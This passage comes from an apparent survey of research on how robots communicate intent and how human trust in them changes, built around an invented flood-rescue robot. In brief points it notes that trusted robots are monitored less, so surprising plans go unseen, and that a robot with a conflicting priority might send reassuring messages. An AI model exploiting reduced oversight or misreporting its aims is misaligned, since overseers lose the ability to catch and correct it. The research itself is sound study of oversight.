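where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the positions of goal i in the two rankings. D is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when they are as far apart as possible. With nine goals, swapping two neighbours gives 0.05, and two random rankings average about 0.67. Schneider concluded that the operators' priorities shifted with the situation, and that the operators agreed with one another closely enough for a system to use a common model for all of them. But there were only seven, they averaged nearly 1,500 flight hours and they came from a single squadron. A volunteer directing a rescue robot for the first time might rank the goals quite differently.

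Researchers could also use D to test whether intent is shared, by comparing the robot's ranking of its goals with the ranking its partner thinks it has. They would need to use the score with some care, because it weights a swap at the top of the list the same as one at the bottom, even though confusing the robot's first two goals could matter a great deal and confusing its last two might never affect the search.

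### Timing and channel

Priorities and limits are worth explaining before the search, when the partner has time to question them. Once the robot is moving, she mainly needs to know what has changed and why. Holder divides communication with military robots similarly, with overall objectives and priorities exchanged during planning and short reports during action.

Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, combine content, timing and channel in one design space. A designer chooses what to reveal (one of three levels of transparency), when (whether the message concerns an immediate action, a short sequence of actions or a long-term goal) and how (through sight, hearing or touch). They illustrate it with three cases:

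- A delivery drone beeps as it descends into a yard, to alert people nearby.
- A factory robot vibrates a device worn by a worker when it is ready for them to start drilling together.
- A self-driving car projects two possible routes onto the road before a trip, with the time and cost of each, and the driver chooses.

These examples illustrate how to use the scheme, but they don't show that people would understand the signals. The drone's beep may not even communicate intent, since it alerts pedestrians to the drone but doesn't indicate where it will land or whether it will wait for them to move. Li and colleagues can include it because their levels differ from the SAT model's. Their first level covers only the system's current condition, and they move goals up to the second level and planned actions to the third.

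They advise sending information about the current state immediately and holding back predictions until the person has a quiet moment. That order would be wrong for the flood robot's partner, who needs the prediction within seconds. "Possible survivor at riverbank, leaving route" is short enough to read at once, and the robot should send it before it turns, because afterwards she will already be guessing why. It can report the delay in the house search later.

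Their advice on channels fits the case better. Sound attracts attention but can get lost in noise. Vibration is private and works in a loud place but can't express much, and a visual display shows well where things are. They recommend starting with a noticeable signal and following it with the details. The robot could sound a tone in the truck, or vibrate a wristband if the engine is running, and then draw its new path on the partner's map.

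### Motion as a message

A robot can also reveal its goal by the way it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, which is usually the most efficient path. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two adjacent objects. A straight reach is efficient but ambiguous, while an early curve away from the other object takes longer but makes the choice obvious.

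Dragan and colleagues turned legibility into a score. For a path ξ that starts at S, lasts for time T and leads to the goal G\*, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) states it as

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | ξ up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

with both integrals running from 0 to T. P(G\* | ξ up to t) is the probability that an observer would give to the true goal after watching the robot until time t. The weight T − t shrinks as the robot travels, so the first half of the trip makes up three quarters of the total weight. A score near 1 means that an observer could tell almost from the start where the robot was going.

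The observer's probability for any goal G, when the robot has reached point x, is

P(G | ξ up to t) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→x) − C\*(x→G)) / exp(−C\*(S→G))

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, C is the cost of the path so far, and C\* is the cost of the best possible path between two points. If cost is distance, the observer considers a goal G less likely the bigger the detour the robot would have made if it were heading there.

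Suppose the partner thinks the flood robot is equally likely to be going to the next house or to the riverbank. The robot sets off straight for the riverbank, and its path so far would be a one-unit detour if it were going to the house. The odds are then e to 1, so she should give the riverbank a probability of about 73%. The robot can make its destination clearer by swinging wide, which might add half a unit to its trip to the riverbank but 3.5 units to a trip to the house. The difference is now three units, and the probability rises to about 95%.

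A robot can exaggerate its motion too much when it tries to show its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far the robot could stray from the motion people expect. Exaggeration within that limit made the robot's goal significantly easier to read, but when the robot went past it, people found the motion confusing and became significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

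Legible motion would help the flood robot's partner less than it would help someone standing in the street, because she is watching a symbol on a map, where a slight curve may not show. The formula also divides probability only among the goals the observer has in mind, so if she has never considered the riverbank, the robot's swing towards it may look like bad steering. Even if she guesses the destination correctly, she won't know whether the robot is going there because it detected a person or because its navigation failed.

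### The return path

So far, nearly all the communication has come from the robot. But the robot may have misunderstood its partner, who perhaps wanted the houses searched first because another crew was already on the riverbank. Announcing the turn clearly would at least expose the disagreement, but it would be better to find it before the search begins.

Army commanders check that subordinates have understood them with a backbrief, in which the subordinates describe their plans. Holder recommends giving people a similar way to confirm or correct a robot's plans. He also draws on research into conversation by Herbert Clark and colleagues, who distinguish repeating someone's words from showing an understanding of them. If the robot answers "find survivors", its partner learns only that it received the instruction. If it says "I will leave the houses unfinished if I detect someone by the river",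 she can tell it about the other crew.

The person also needs to be able to correct the system during the mission. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, propose that the human should have a "privileged loop" into the system's decisions. In their example, a planning system has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot is behind schedule and the job has become more urgent. The operator can give timeliness more weight and review the system's new plan, or suggest sending a drone and have the system work out the consequences. The system makes such corrections possible by disclosing its reasons. As *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) points out, an operator can tell a system to ignore an unimportant constraint only if she knows the system is taking it into account.

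When a system infers a person's priorities instead of asking for them, the person should be able to see and change its estimate, as Schneider recommends. He notes that the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental assistant for helicopter crews, was initially designed to infer the crew's intent without asking, but that its researchers came to see communication about the current task as a key to making it work.

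The flood robot's stop button is a poorer return path because the robot can't tell why the partner pressed it. She might think the robot is lost, prefer to finish the houses, or have seen a rescue crew on the bank. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) explores whether the timing of people's corrections gives a robot extra evidence about the goal. That could narrow down the possibilities, but the robot would still have to guess her reason.

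A robot can also show its guess about a person's goal through movement. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) covers tasks in which a person and a robot jointly control motion and the robot has to infer the person's goal. Its method scores each possible robot action by comparing how likely the action would be if the person were pursuing the inferred goal with how likely it would be under the most easily confused alternative. A high-scoring action lets the person see which goal the robot has inferred and steer it away if the guess is wrong.

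Holder, Huang and colleagues write in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that researchers have paid much less attention to the information people give machines than to the information machines give people. Holder warns that briefing a robot could take so much work that it defeats the purpose of having one. A partner who is also directing a boat will not want to approve every turn. She could instead confirm the robot's priorities once, before the search, and answer questions only when something happens that those priorities don't cover. Her answers also have to reach the part of the software that chooses the route. If the robot acknowledges that another crew is covering the riverbank but doesn't change its ranking of goals, it will go there anyway.

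## How does trust rise and fall over repeated encounters?

The flood robot's partner may have done twenty searches with it before the one in which it turns towards the river. Those searches determine how much she trusts it at the start of that one, and the turn will affect how much she trusts it next time. Several research groups have written equations for this process, but most of the equations predict trust from how well the machine performs and leave out what the person thinks it is trying to do.

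### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally. After each task, predicted trust is

trust = a / (a + b)

where a is the weight of good experience so far and b is the weight of bad experience. Every success adds an amount wₛ to a, and every failure adds an amount w_f to b. The starting values of a and b stand for the person's attitude before the first task. Formally, a and b define a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1, and the prediction is its mean.

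As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the partner's tally is a = 8 and b = 2, so her trust is 0.80. If the robot then fails and the failure has a weight of 3, her trust drops to 8/13, or about 0.62. If each success has a weight of 1, it takes twelve successes to return her trust to 20/25, or 0.80.

The failure's extra weight is only part of the reason. Even if it had a weight of 1, recovery would take four successes, because most of her experience is already good and one more success barely changes the ratio. In general, the number of successes that will undo one failure is

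n = (w_f / wₛ) × (a / b)

With the same weights, a partner whose trust was 0.50 would need three successes to recover, and one whose trust was 0.95 would need 57. A long history makes the drop in trust smaller but doesn't reduce the number of successes needed to recover. At a = 80 and b = 20, the same failure lowers trust only to 0.78, but recovery still takes twelve successes.

If the robot's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f). With wₛ = 1 and w_f = 3, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75.

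Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, who each steered four simulated drones through 100 trials while checking the drones' images for threats. They had help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they rated their trust after every trial. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and its predictions had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.085 when the model received a rating only every 25 trials, so its accuracy depends partly on how often people report their trust.

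An older model by Lee and Moray, which predicts trust from previous trust, performance and faults, had an error of 0.101. OPTIMo, which also learns from what the supervisor does, had an error of 0.139. But this is a poor test of OPTIMo as designed, because Guo and Yang removed its information about people's interventions so that all the models used the same data.

Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability stays constant, every task either succeeds or fails, and the result is known at once. The flood robot doesn't fit any of these assumptions very well. For example, its partner might wait an hour to learn whether the heat signature was a person.

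### Inferring trust from interventions

A partner who is also directing a boat can't rate her trust every few minutes, but she does press buttons. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, uses such actions as evidence. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes it as a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by probabilities and repeated at each time step. Its inputs are:

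- the robot's performance, estimated from how often its software fails
- whether the supervisor took over the controls
- whether there was an external reason to take over, such as a new target
- button presses reporting that trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same
- occasional ratings of trust

The model starts with a prediction from performance alone:

expected trust = previous trust + ω_b + ω_p·p + ω_d·(p − p′)

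Here p is the robot's performance now and p′ its performance one step earlier. The three ω values differ from person to person and represent a general drift, the effect of current performance and the effect of a change in performance. OPTIMo then adjusts the prediction to fit what the supervisor did. People are more likely to take over when their trust is low or falling, so a takeover lowers the estimate, but by less if there was an external reason for it. The output is a probability for every possible level of trust, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

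Xu fitted the model separately to each of 21 robotics researchers, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. Xu used five one-minute sessions to fit the model and five to test it. For one participant whose results Xu reports in detail, the model's predictions of trust ratings were typically off by 0.09, and it correctly predicted 72% of the time whether the participant would intervene.

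In this participant's model, losses also outweigh gains, though by much less than in the Beta example. Three seconds of good performance raised trust by 0.0064, while the first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118 and each further three seconds lowered it by 0.0089. But trust rose by an extra amount when performance first improved after a failure, so six good seconds more than made up for three bad ones. How long a loss lasts therefore depends on the model and the person, and the twelve successes in the Beta example are not a general rule.

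OPTIMo's main limitation for studying intent is that its trust ratings could not show whether beliefs about intent mattered. Xu's tutorial distinguished trust in a robot's performance from trust in its intentions, and asked participants to leave intentions aside. Even so, several participants reported that their trust changed when the robot did something unpredictable.

### Performance compared with expectation

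Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, measure a system's performance against what the person has come to expect. They asked 51 participants to supervise a formation of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a 50 km by 50 km area. Participants could widen the formation to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. Participants also solved subtraction problems and reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points.

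The model's input, P, is the rate at which the robots have recently found survivors minus half their average rate since the start. Trust then changes according to

T(next) = A·T(now) + B·P + G

A is the share of current trust that carries over, B is the effect of performance, and G is a constant drift. The model is called "switched linear" because it uses one set of these numbers when P is negative and another when P is zero or more. Each set has two other versions, one for trust near 0% and one for trust near 100%, to keep the predicted trust percentage between 0% and 100%, which makes six modes in all.

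When Williams and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, B was 13.6 for shortfalls and 11.1 for performance above expectation. A shortfall therefore moved trust about 23% more than an equally large gain. They then sorted people into three groups by how their trust carried over from one moment to the next:

| Group | Share of people | B for a shortfall | B for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 24.2 | 8.9 |
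| Pessimistic | 32.6% | −2.7 | −4.8 |
| Optimistic | about 8% | 202 | 114 |

(The shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which adds up to 49 instead of 51.) Taken literally, the negative values mean that finding survivors faster than expected lowered the pessimists' trust, which is strange. It seems more likely that these people were responding to something the search rate didn't capture.

Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second. The group models had smaller worst-case errors than the single model for everybody. For the pessimists and optimists, the group models also did better than models fitted to each individual, which had fit the quirks of the first session too closely.

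The measure of performance is crude, however. It records a shortfall when a formation that is working perfectly crosses an area with no survivors, and also when the supervisor has spread the robots too wide. The "expectation" is also only an average of past results, and doesn't capture what the person believes the robots are trying to do.

### Differences between people

Trust changes differently in different people, which complicates researchers' common claim that it is quick to lose and slow to gain. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) fitted the Beta model to 130 people who worked with a threat detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. They found the same types of people that Guo and Yang had found in a smaller group. The trust of 91 "Bayesian decision makers" followed the model closely, 25 "disbelievers" had low trust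 throughout, and the trust of 14 "oscillators" swung up and down.

Across all 130 participants, a failure had an average weight of 2.57 and a success 1.64, which fits the saying. But among the Bayesian decision makers, successes weighed more than failures, 2.21 against 1.88. The disbelievers produced the overall asymmetry, with average weights of 6.48 for a failure and 0.43 for a success.

Even without giving failures extra weight, the majority could lose trust faster than they gained it, because trust is calculated as the ratio a/(a + b). Their average starting values were about a = 232 and b = 128, which gives a trust of 0.64. From there, a failure lowers trust by 0.0033 and a success raises it by 0.0022.

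The oscillators are harder to interpret because Chung and Yang identified them partly by how badly the Beta model predicted their trust ratings. These people may have been reacting to something other than the detector's record, or rating their trust inconsistently.

Disbelievers also checked the detector's advice against the images more often than the Bayesian decision makers did (in 78% of trials versus 51%) and followed it blindly less often (18% versus 42%). The detector was wrong about a third of the time, but disbelievers weren't significantly better at finding threats despite their extra checking. They also did worse at their other task, keeping a drifting circle on target.

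Chung and Yang also tried to predict each person's type from seven traits, including neuroticism and expectations of automation. They were right 70% of the time, about as often as if they had called everyone a Bayesian decision maker, although their method did identify some of the disbelievers and oscillators. A designer could probably learn more about a new partner's trust by watching a few encounters than by giving them a personality questionnaire.

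### Capability, strategy and causes of failure

The machine may vary as well as the person. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people each search a grid for odd-looking circles 63 times alongside a software agent. The agent reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it found. Its colour showed which kind it was, but participants had to work out what the colours meant. It searched row by row, at random or by going straight to each target.

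More capable agents earned more trust. On a scale from each person's lowest rating (0) to their highest (1), the average rating was about 0.2 for the weakest agent and 0.55 for the strongest. But capability explained only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the order of encounters also mattered. Adding the history of previous trials to the predictions cut their error from 0.097 to 0.067 for people who met a different capability in nearly every trial. For people who met one capability at a time, in long blocks, the error fell from 0.062 to 0.048. The same agent might therefore get a different rating depending on which agents its partner had worked with just before.

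The experiment provides less evidence about strategy. In an earlier analysis, Dekarske and Joshi found that people rated agents higher when their strategies were easier to read. The later model omits strategy because its effect overlapped statistically with that of capability. Going straight to each target was the most effective search strategy, but it looked much like random movement, so an observer could have mistaken the best searcher for the worst.

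Trust also depends on the cause of a poor result. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (Kaneko and Yamada, 2024) cites a study of autonomous vehicles by Luo, which found that changes in performance affected trust more when they came from inside the system, such as from a failed sensor, than when they came from roadworks or congestion. Xu found that supervisors reacted differently depending on whether a robot misbehaved because it lacked training, had reached the limit of its abilities or failed for no apparent reason. The Beta model gives a poor result the same weight whatever its cause. People can distinguish between these cases only if they know the cause, and a robot slowed by debris looks the same on the partner's map as one with a weak motor.

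### What usage data can show

Companies that sell software agents can observe far more encounters than any laboratory. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its agent for writing software. New users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study. The summary also gives interruption rates of 5% for new users and about 9% for experienced users.

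In its text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual shift towards autonomy as a sign of growing trust. It adds that the default setting required manual approval, so part of the shift may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves.

These figures probably reflect a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users therefore hand over more but also interrupt more, which would be contradictory if approvals and interruptions both measured trust. Their reliance has changed, but their trust could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The comparison also leaves out people who lost trust early and stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions.

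Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows that people's reliance on an agent depends heavily on what they have to approve. Users accepted 97% of the agent's requests to carry out single actions but rejected 39% of its plans. Anthropic suspects that many people approve single actions by reflex. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily show distrust either, since the user may have wanted something else.

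In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default for new sessions on several of its plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. A user who did nothing would then have delegated more than the day before, even though their trust had not changed.

When participants in Xu's laboratory study repeated the same flights, they took over about as often as before, but their trust ratings changed. Dekarske and colleagues warn that measures of behaviour may capture only reliance, so they asked people about their trust directly. The figures from Claude Code don't include trust ratings.

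### Harmless surprises and faults

Before applying the Beta model to the flood robot's turn, someone has to decide whether the turn was a success, a failure, or neither, because the equation doesn't determine this. In the worked example, the partner's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.62 if the turn counts as a failure, rises to 0.82 if it counts as a success, and stays at 0.80 if it doesn't count at all.

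The other models have a similar gap. If the partner presses the stop button, OPTIMo lowers its estimate of her trust unless someone has recorded an external reason, and misreading the turn isn't one of the reasons it accepts. The model by Williams and colleagues would record a shortfall for a robot that leaves a street full of survivors to reach one person by the river.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, show how much such labels matter. Their simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves and could ask its supervisor for help. They labelled a request for help as a good experience if obstacles blocked the robot's path, and as a bad one if the path was clear. Their fitted model suggested that asking for help with difficult objects could raise trust. They also labelled every interruption by the supervisor as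 a bad experience, reasoning that the supervisor must have expected the robot to fail. By that rule, if the flood robot's partner stopped it because she thought it was lost, the interruption would be labelled a bad experience even though the robot had turned for a good reason.

Mangalindan and colleagues could set their labels in advance because they knew how difficult each object was, but the flood robot's partner has to judge the turn from what she believes the robot is trying to do. A model based only on performance has no variable for that belief, so if a message from the robot changed her judgment, the model's prediction would stay the same until someone changed the label.

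## How can stated intent enter a model of trust?

A trust model that includes a person's belief about a robot's intent has to represent how she decides whether an unexpected action succeeded or failed. She weighs the possible reasons for the action, and a message from the robot gives her more evidence about which is right.

### Working out why the robot turned

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose the flood robot leaves its route during another search, and its partner considers three possibilities. The robot may be sound, in which case it has a good reason. It may have a fault. Or it may work properly but have a priority that conflicts with hers, such as protecting its battery. Before the search, she assigned these possibilities probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, respectively. She thinks a sound robot would leave its route in 10% of searches, and a robot with either a fault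 or a conflicting priority would do so in 60%.

She applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the behaviour under that explanation, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The products are 0.08, 0.09 and 0.03, so the probabilities become 0.40 for a good reason, 0.45 for a fault and 0.15 for a conflicting priority. She was confident in the robot at first, but robots that work properly rarely leave their routes, so a fault is now slightly more likely than a good reason.

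The robot then sends "route blocked, going round". She thinks a sound robot that had left its route would send this message 90% of the time, a faulty one 20%, and one with a conflicting priority 60%, since it would have something to hide. The same calculation now gives probabilities of 0.67 that the robot is sound, 0.17 that it is faulty and 0.17 that it has a conflicting priority.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer built the robot to report its priorities frankly, and the robot sends "leaving the search to save battery". If she expects this message 5% of the time from a sound robot, 5% from a faulty one and 90% from one with a conflicting priority, her probabilities for the three cases become 0.11, 0.13 and 0.76.

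The Beta rule can use these probabilities instead of a fixed label of success or failure. Starting from the same tally as before (a = 8 and b = 2), the partner adds the probability of a good reason to a and three times the remaining probability to b.

| What the partner observes | Good reason | Fault | Conflicting priority | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
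| A turn, from a robot that can't send messages | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| A turn and "route blocked, going round" | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| A turn and "leaving the search to save battery" | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

A message helps only if it is informative and the intent is acceptable. If all three kinds of robot sent "route blocked" equally often, the partner would learn nothing from it, and her trust would fall to 0.69, the same as if the robot had been silent. The battery message is very informative, but it lowers her trust the most because she doesn't share the robot's priority.

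Even the reassuring message leaves her trust lower than before the turn. With these weights, her trust falls unless she is more than 92% sure that the robot had a good reason to turn. To make her that sure, a message would have to be at least 18 times as likely to come from a sound robot as from one of the others, and "route blocked" is only three times as likely. A photograph of the blocked road might come closer, since a lost robot could seldom provide one.

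Silence is also evidence if the partner knows that the robot could have sent the message. A silent turn then lowers her probability of a good reason to 0.09 and her trust to 0.63. Beforehand, she should expect a message with a probability of 54%, and her probability of a good reason, averaged over the two outcomes, is still 0.40. For any message, this average equals the probability she started with. If her estimates are right, messages help her tell sound robots from faulty ones without raising her trust in robots on average. After a turn, her trust would average 0.73 for sound robots and 0.65 for faulty ones, compared with 0.69 for both if neither could send messages. If stating intent raised trust in every kind of robot, people must have been too suspicious beforehand, or they must be underestimating how often bad robots send reassuring messages.

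### Explicability and model reconciliation

Researchers in automated planning treat a misreading as a difference between two models of the same task. In the framework of Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, the robot has one model and its human supervisor has another, which includes her beliefs about the robot. Each model contains a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions with their costs, requirements and effects. The robot finds its plan using its own model, and the supervisor expects a plan that makes sense in hers. The explicability of a plan π is

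EX(π) = −δ(π_E, π)

where π_E is the plan she expects and δ is the distance between the two plans, which researchers often measure as a difference in cost. A score of 0 means that the robot does exactly what she expects.

The robot can improve its score by following the plan its partner expects, even if that plan is less efficient. It can also explain itself, changing her model until its own plan looks best to her, which researchers call model reconciliation. A "minimally complete explanation" is the smallest set of facts that achieves this. If the flood robot's partner already expects it to help people in danger before searching more houses, "heat signature at the riverbank" may be enough. If she doesn't know the robot has this priority, the explanation has to include it. Stated intent can therefore enter the model as a correction to the human's beliefs about the robot's goals.

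Explaining takes time and effort, so the framework adds the cost of communication to the cost of the plan. The robot must then decide when the extra cost is worthwhile. For each new task, it can choose a perfectly explicable plan (either the one the supervisor expects or one it has explained), its lowest-cost plan with no explanation, or a compromise between the two.

The choice depends on how much the supervisor trusts the robot, because she monitors it less as her trust rises. Zahedi and Sreedharan divide trust into levels and assume that a perfectly explicable plan always raises it by one level, unless it is already at the top. For any other plan, if ω is the probability that she is watching, trust

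- rises one level with probability 1 − ω
- stays the same with probability ω × P(EX)
- falls one level with probability ω × (1 − P(EX))

P(EX) is a probability that increases with the plan's explicability. If the person isn't watching, she learns only that the robot reached its goal, so she trusts it more. If she is watching a strange plan, she may stop it, and the robot incurs the cost of the unfinished work and a penalty for missing the goal. For each level of trust, a higher-level Markov decision process (a standard method for making decisions that affect later ones) finds the choice that minimises expected long-run costs.

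In a simulated Mars rover task with four levels of trust, the best policy was to follow the explicable plan at the three lower levels and the lowest-cost plan at the highest. Starting from the lowest trust level, this policy had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for always following the explicable plan.

Zahedi and Sreedharan also tested the approach on 79 people, nearly all of them students. Each participant supervised a robot for ten rounds as it moved around a grid to do tasks such as fetching coffee. Participants saw a different map from the robot's, so the robot's best route looked wrong to them. They earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal and could earn another 100 by labelling images instead of watching it, but they lost 200 if it failed.

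One group worked with a "trust-aware" robot, which followed the expected route at the two lower levels of trust and the lowest-cost route at the two higher levels. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 for this robot, 0.55 for one that chose between the routes at random, and 0.39 for one that always took the lowest-cost route. A robot that always took the expected route built trust at least as quickly, but its total cost, including the time people spent monitoring it, averaged 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot. This difference depends heavily on the design of the tasks, because in one of them the expected route had a cost of 500 and the lowest-cost route had a cost of 19.

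The robots in this study gave no explanations and earned trust by doing what people expected, so the results can't show whether a message would have worked as well. Zahedi and Sreedharan leave open whether people respond the same way to a plan they expected and to one that makes sense only after an explanation.

The study does support the assumption about monitoring. In the other three groups, people watched the robot an estimated 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust, and 64%, 52% and 23% of the time at successively higher levels. A surprising plan is therefore much less risky for a robot that people already trust, because they probably won't see it.

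The framework leaves out two features of the worked example. It assumes the supervisor believes whatever the robot tells her, so an explanation from a faulty robot changes her model as much as one from a sound robot. It also does not represent her opinion of the robot's goal. If the flood robot explained that it was protecting its battery, driving back to the truck would become perfectly explicable, and the framework would predict a rise in trust.

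### What people believe and what they want

A later framework adds the missing parts. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, assume that the person has several possible models of the robot in mind and gives each a probability. She also has a separate model of how someone should ideally do the task, and from this she forms a "contract", which is a standard that the robot's behaviour should meet. Her trust increases with

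P(C) = Σ P(C | M) × P(M)

where P(M) is the probability she gives to each model M of the robot, and P(C | M) is how likely she thinks a robot of that kind is to fulfil the contract C. The worked example has the same structure, with three kinds of robot and a contract that the robot should leave its route only for a good reason. Watching the robot or hearing its explanation changes P(M). An honest admission of a conflicting priority makes an unsuitable model more likely and lowers trust, as it should.

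In this framework, a person's trust is calibrated if her P(C) equals the robot's actual probability of fulfilling the contract. The contract can cover the robot's goals as well as its competence, which avoids the problem with judging how much trust a system deserves by its capabilities alone.

A second equation predicts whether she will rely on the robot. She accepts its decision if

P(C) × U₊ + (1 − P(C)) × U₋ > −K

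where U₊ is the value of a decision that fulfils the contract, U₋ is the (usually negative) value of one that doesn't, and K is the cost of refusing. Suppose that letting the flood robot continue is worth 10 if it has a good reason and −20 if it doesn't, and that stopping it costs 5. The partner should then let it continue if she is more than 50% sure of a good reason. She would stop the silent robot (0.40) and the one saving its battery (0.11), but not the one that reported a blocked route (0.67). If a bad turn could cost a life and was worth −100, she would need to be 86% sure and would stop all three. A message can therefore raise trust without changing what the person does.

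Zahedi and colleagues tested parts of the framework on 123 people, who read about a block-moving robot, watched a video of it and rated their trust before and after. Each person saw one of three scenarios, in either a good or a bad version:

| Scenario | Good version | Bad version | Change in overall trust after the bad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The robot lifts a heavy block | It fails to lift the block | Significant fall |
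| Process | It takes the easiest block to reach | It first moves other blocks out of the way for no reason | Significant rise |
| Purpose | It helps the participant's friend win a contest | It helps the friend's rival | Fall, but not significant |

The good versions raised trust in every scenario. The rise after the inefficient process suggests that people care more about whether a robot finishes its task than how. The result for purpose is only weak evidence that they don't much mind whose side the robot is on, because none of the questionnaire's items on purpose covers whether the robot shares their goals. One item, for instance, covers whether people have faith that the robot will complete its task when they are unsure, so a robot that competently helped the wrong player could still score well. Only 18 people saw the robot help the wrong player, and they ended up trusting it significantly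 less than those who saw it help the friend.

The robot in the videos did not state its intent, so participants had to infer it from what they saw. The study supports the idea that changing people's beliefs about a robot changes their trust, but it doesn't show how much a message would change those beliefs.

### Transparency as a control input

In control engineering, a controller adjusts an input to steer a system, as a thermostat adjusts the heating. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) uses transparency as the input and treats the person's trust as part of the system to be steered.

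Nobody can observe trust directly, so they use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which estimates hidden states from visible behaviour. In their model, trust is either low or high, and so is workload. The machine can see whether the person accepts its advice, which depends on trust, and how long she takes to respond, which depends on workload. It updates its estimate by

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

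with the sum running over the possible earlier states s. Here b(s) is the probability that the person was in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that she moved to state s′ after the machine's action a, and P(o | s′) is the chance of the observed behaviour o in the new state. The action has three parts: the recommendation, whether the previous recommendation was right, and the level of transparency. The controller can choose only the transparency.

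To fit the model, Akash and colleagues analysed data from 196 people who each searched three sets of 15 simulated buildings. A robot advised them to wear light armour, which took three seconds, or heavy armour, which took seven. People who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time. At low transparency, it reported only whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger it sensed, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building.

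In three of the four combinations of recommendation and previous experience, high transparency was the most likely to turn high trust into low trust. Akash and colleagues think the images helped people notice when the robot was wrong. If so, much of the lost trust had been undeserved. After correct advice, low transparency was best at keeping trust high when the robot next recommended light armour, the riskier advice to follow.

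They then built controllers that balanced correct decisions against speed. When the two mattered equally, the controller never showed the images. When correct decisions mattered much more, it showed the images to people who were very likely in the high-trust state, to stop them from accepting bad advice. In tests on 197 more people, always showing the images produced the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive controllers fell between constant low and constant high transparency on both measures. They let designers choose a trade-off, but did not outperform every fixed setting on both measures.

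In this model, the hidden trust state is also almost the same as agreement with the robot. People in the high-trust state accepted about 98% of its recommendations, and people in the low-trust state rejected more than 99%. The model does not include ratings of trust.

None of the three levels of transparency told people about the robot's priorities. To add stated intent, researchers could treat each possible statement as another input to the model and measure how it affects people in each state. People can take in a statement such as "I put your safety ahead of speed" much more quickly than seven images, but it is harder to check.

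A robot's statements of intent could come directly from the software that makes its decisions. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill) describes templates that turn the parts of a robot's decision model, a POMDP, into sentences. The robot's beliefs become a statement of confidence, its observations a report of what its sensors detected, and its expected rewards a statement of what its choice is expected to achieve. The rewards include the weight given to a teammate's health compared with finishing quickly, so a sentence based on them can reveal whether the robot is benevolent.

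Wang and colleagues tested only the sentences about confidence and observations, in an experiment with usable data from 140 participants. These explanations had no significant effect on trust in a robot that was always right. For a robot with a faulty camera, average trust in its ability was 4.31 out of 7 without explanations, 6.15 with statements of confidence and 6.07 with sensor reports. The robot that was always right scored 6.39 without explanations.

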